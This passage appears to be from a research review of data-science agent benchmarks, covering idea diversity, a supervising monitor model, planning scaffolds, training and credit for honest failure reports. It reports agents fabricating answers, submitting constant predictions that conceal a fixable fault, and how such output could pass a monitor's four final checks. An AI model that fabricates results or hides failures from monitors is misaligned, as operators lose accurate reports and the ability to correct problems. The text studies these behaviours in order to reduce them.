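An agent with several different plans is less likely to get stuck when one of them fails. Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied 11,000 trajectories and found that agents with more varied first ideas won more medals. But the stronger language models also had more varied ideas, so the correlation could just reflect the models' ability.

To separate the two, they changed the variety of ideas directly. They ran DeepSeek-R1 ten times on each MLE-bench Lite competition in two scaffolds. Normally, these scaffolds give the model its earlier ideas and instructions to propose something different, starting with a minimal solution, then two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones. In the changed version, they told the model to propose similar ideas. The share of tasks on which the first five ideas used at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%.

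The medal rate fell by 6.9 points in one scaffold and 8.4 in the other. The valid-submission rate fell from 98% to 92% and 90%. Most of the missing submissions came from two contests on converting written text into its spoken form, one in English and one in Russian. The agents kept trying T5, a neural network that turns one text into another, and running out of time. Agents with the normal prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had also planned other approaches.

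Two contests make up 9% of the task set, so failing most runs on them is enough to explain nearly all of the drop in valid files. Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that they also account for about half of the lost medals. Variety mainly helped the agent here by eventually leading it to a plan it could carry out.

The car-pose agent's plans were similarly narrow, since both of its substitutes for cv2 relied on the masks. However, the agents in the experiment ended without a valid file instead of submitting a constant, so the results don't show how variety affects fallbacks. The experiment also tested whether asking for similar ideas hurts, not whether more variety than usual helps. Changing the temperature had no effect on the medal rate.

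### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to their experiment with broken tools. It is a stronger model than any of the four agents it supervised. Once an error appears, the monitor reads the record after every step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times per run. Its instructions list giving up after one error as a known failure.

The monitor also checks the final answer in four ways:

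- **Grounding:** code rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool's output.
- **Missing values:** if the answer contains nothing to check, the agent has to restate its result.
- **Recalculation:** code rejects totals, averages and counts that don't match the retrieved rows.
- **Drift:** a language model judges whether the answer addresses a materially different question from the one in the task.

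After a rejection, the agent receives an explanation and may revise its answer once.

| Outcome | No monitor | Full monitor | Monitor without the drift check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 33.0% | 31.9% |

The two Llama models improved most, from 19% to 39% correct for the smaller one and from 33% to 55% for the larger. Some of this gain may come from the stronger model's advice rather than the checks, since Kaynar and colleagues did not have Sonnet attempt the tasks itself. The monitor also needs many supervision calls, an average of 6.4 per run, in which the agents took about 11 steps. The final checks add at most one more call.

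A constant prediction could pass all four final checks. If the car-pose agent had quoted its median distance in the summary, the answer would have contained a checkable value that appears in the agent's output and stays the same when recalculated. The file also contains a predicted pose for cars in every photograph, so the submission does not obviously drift from the task.

The step-by-step supervision might have done better, since the cv2 error would have triggered it. But the agent tried alternatives after that error, so the monitor would have had to detect that they were poor. A reviewer that critiques the method, like the one Naik and colleagues added on DSGym's hard split, is closer to what prediction tasks need.

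### Planning and validation steps

Some scaffolds build planning and checking into every run. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested one with four phases: plan, run, verify and resolve. The model first writes down the goals, the files it is likely to need and what the answer should cover. The agent then works as usual with this plan in its instructions. Afterward, a language model and a format check examine the answer. If a check fails, the scaffold either starts another attempt with corrections or requests human help.

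In each task, the agent had to prepare raw data with hidden problems, such as unconverted units or a source that covers only some of the cases. Chen and Arifuzzaman scored the data and the agent's warnings about these problems separately. With the scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 90% of the relevant warnings, up from 74%, and its mean task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. It used 1.36 times as many tokens on average.

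They traced the 0.18-point gain in the task score to its sources:

| Source | Change in mean score |
|---|---|
| Better first attempts after planning | +0.103 |
| Accepting answers with a harmless formatting mistake | +0.087 |
| Verifying and trying again | +0.011 |
| Tasks on which the scaffold did worse | −0.019 |

Nearly half of the gain came from more tolerant handling of the answer, not from better work by the agent. Without the scaffold, Haiku wrapped 15% of its answers in an extra layer of formatting that the grader could not read. Planning helped, but checking afterwards added little. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did not improve. The warnings were about flaws in the data, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would be as open about using a poor method.

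*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov et al., 2026) tested a similar idea on prediction tasks with tabular data. Eight language models each attempted ten tasks six times, giving 480 runs per set-up. In the structured version, the agent chooses between stages such as planning, inspecting the data, modelling, validating and repairing code. It must build a working candidate early, and the scaffold controls when it may stop. The quality score is 0 for a trivial baseline and 1 for a reference model.

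| Set-up | Mean quality, missing scores as zero | Mean quality of scored runs | Valid completion | Valid completion after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.536 | 0.604 | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Unstructured agent | 0.527 | 0.762 | 69.2% | 47.0% |
| Repeated fresh attempts | 0.686 | 0.716 | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Structured agent | 0.754 | 0.779 | 96.9% | 93.4% |

When the unstructured agent finished, its models were nearly as good as the structured agent's. If it had finished as often, its overall quality would have been about 0.74, so roughly nine-tenths of the improvement came from finishing more often. Some of that gain may be specific to this benchmark, because 138 of the unstructured runs broke its rules, which the fixed stages make less likely. Even so, the structured agent recovered from errors far more often, and many fallbacks begin with an error.

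Tsymbalov and colleagues accept a solution only if it beats a trivial baseline, so a submission that predicts the median for every row would fail, however well the agent documented it. Their main results don't separate runs that failed this test from runs that failed for other reasons.

Another experiment prompted agents to maximise the environment's reward, which combines predictive performance with credit for planning and good coding practice. The reward hardly changed, and quality on hidden test data fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Rewarding agents for following the right steps is therefore a poor substitute for scoring their predictions.

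### Training on checked examples

Training could teach agents to persist without the scaffold forcing them to. Nie and colleagues trained their small model on 2,000 examples produced with DSGym itself. Agents explored datasets and wrote 3,700 new questions, and they had to solve each one by running code. Agents then attempted the questions in separate runs, and a language model screened the results.

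The trained model, Qwen3-4B, improved on all of these question sets:

| Question set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DABStep-hard (multi-step financial questions) | 2.9% | 33.07% |
| DABStep-easy | 58.33% | 77.78% |
| QRData (statistics and causal reasoning) | 45.27% | 59.36% |
| DSBio (biology) | 6.67% | 21.11% |

The trained model came close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 37.04% on DABStep-hard. The new questions were based on examples from DABStep and QRData, so they probably resembled the test questions. The biology questions were a harder test of what the model had learned, and on those it improved from 6 to 19 correct answers out of 90.

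The training examples included no prediction tasks, and Nie and colleagues report no prediction results for the trained model. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the model's longer runs after training would lead to fewer constant submissions. This would be easy to test, because the untrained model's results on the hard competitions are available for comparison.

*DSWorld* (2026) does cover prediction tasks. It trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 105 machine-learning tasks, using a model that simulates the result of running code. On MLE-bench Lite, the trained agent outperformed a model nearly twice its size that hadn't had this training. Training was about 14 times faster than when the code was actually run, though running the code gave slightly better results. Simulation might also weaken the training bias towards quick programs, since a slow program no longer takes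 hours to return a reward.

### Repairing the environment

Installing a missing library is the simplest fix, but installing cv2 alone would have done little for the car-pose score. This kind of fix removes one obstacle without changing how the agent responds to the next one.

Agents also need to know which packages are installed and how much time they have. DSGym's prompt for data-analysis questions names useful libraries, but its prompt for prediction tasks leaves out both the libraries and the time limits. The agent in Naik and colleagues' iceberg contest didn't know that it had PyTorch, so a list of installed packages would have helped it. Stating the limits would help an agent choose a model that can finish in time.

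Evaluators who want to know how an agent handles faults in a task should keep a faulty version of each task alongside the repaired one and report results for the two separately.

### Credit for an honest report of failure

If cv2 is missing and an agent submits a valid file of constant predictions, it hides a problem that the operator could have fixed had the agent reported it. A benchmark could encourage such reports by giving them more credit than constant predictions. However, agents might then report failure sooner instead of looking for a solution.

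The size of the risk depends on when the agent can claim the credit. Suppose a report earns *r* points, a real model earns *s*, further work costs the equivalent of *c*, and the agent has a chance *p* of success. If it can still report after trying and failing, further work is worthwhile when

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *c* > *r*, or *p*(*s* − *r*) > *c*.

With *s* = 50 and *c* = 2, an agent that gets no credit for reporting should continue if its chance of success is above 4%. A 10-point credit raises this threshold only to 5%, but a 40-point credit raises it to 20%. If the agent loses the credit when an attempt fails, the condition becomes *ps* − *c* > *r*, and even a 10-point credit raises the threshold to 24%. A small credit should therefore do little to discourage effort if it remains available until the end of the run.

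Kaynar and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. When they told agents to report unavailable data and never invent values, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% and honest failure rose from 37.1% to 41.4%. Correct answers fell by only 0.7 points, so most of the additional reports replaced fabrications rather than successful work. Their monitor, which counts an honest report as a good answer, reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrications by 6.9 points but also reduced its correct answers by 5.7, so honest failures rose by 12.6. Neither experiment trained agents with a reward for reporting, which could have a stronger effect than an instruction.

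Agents might also learn to write convincing reports without having tried much. A grader could require each report to list the errors, the alternatives the agent tried and the best held-out score it reached, then check this list against the trajectory. If the agent had tried nothing reasonable after the first error, the report would earn no credit.
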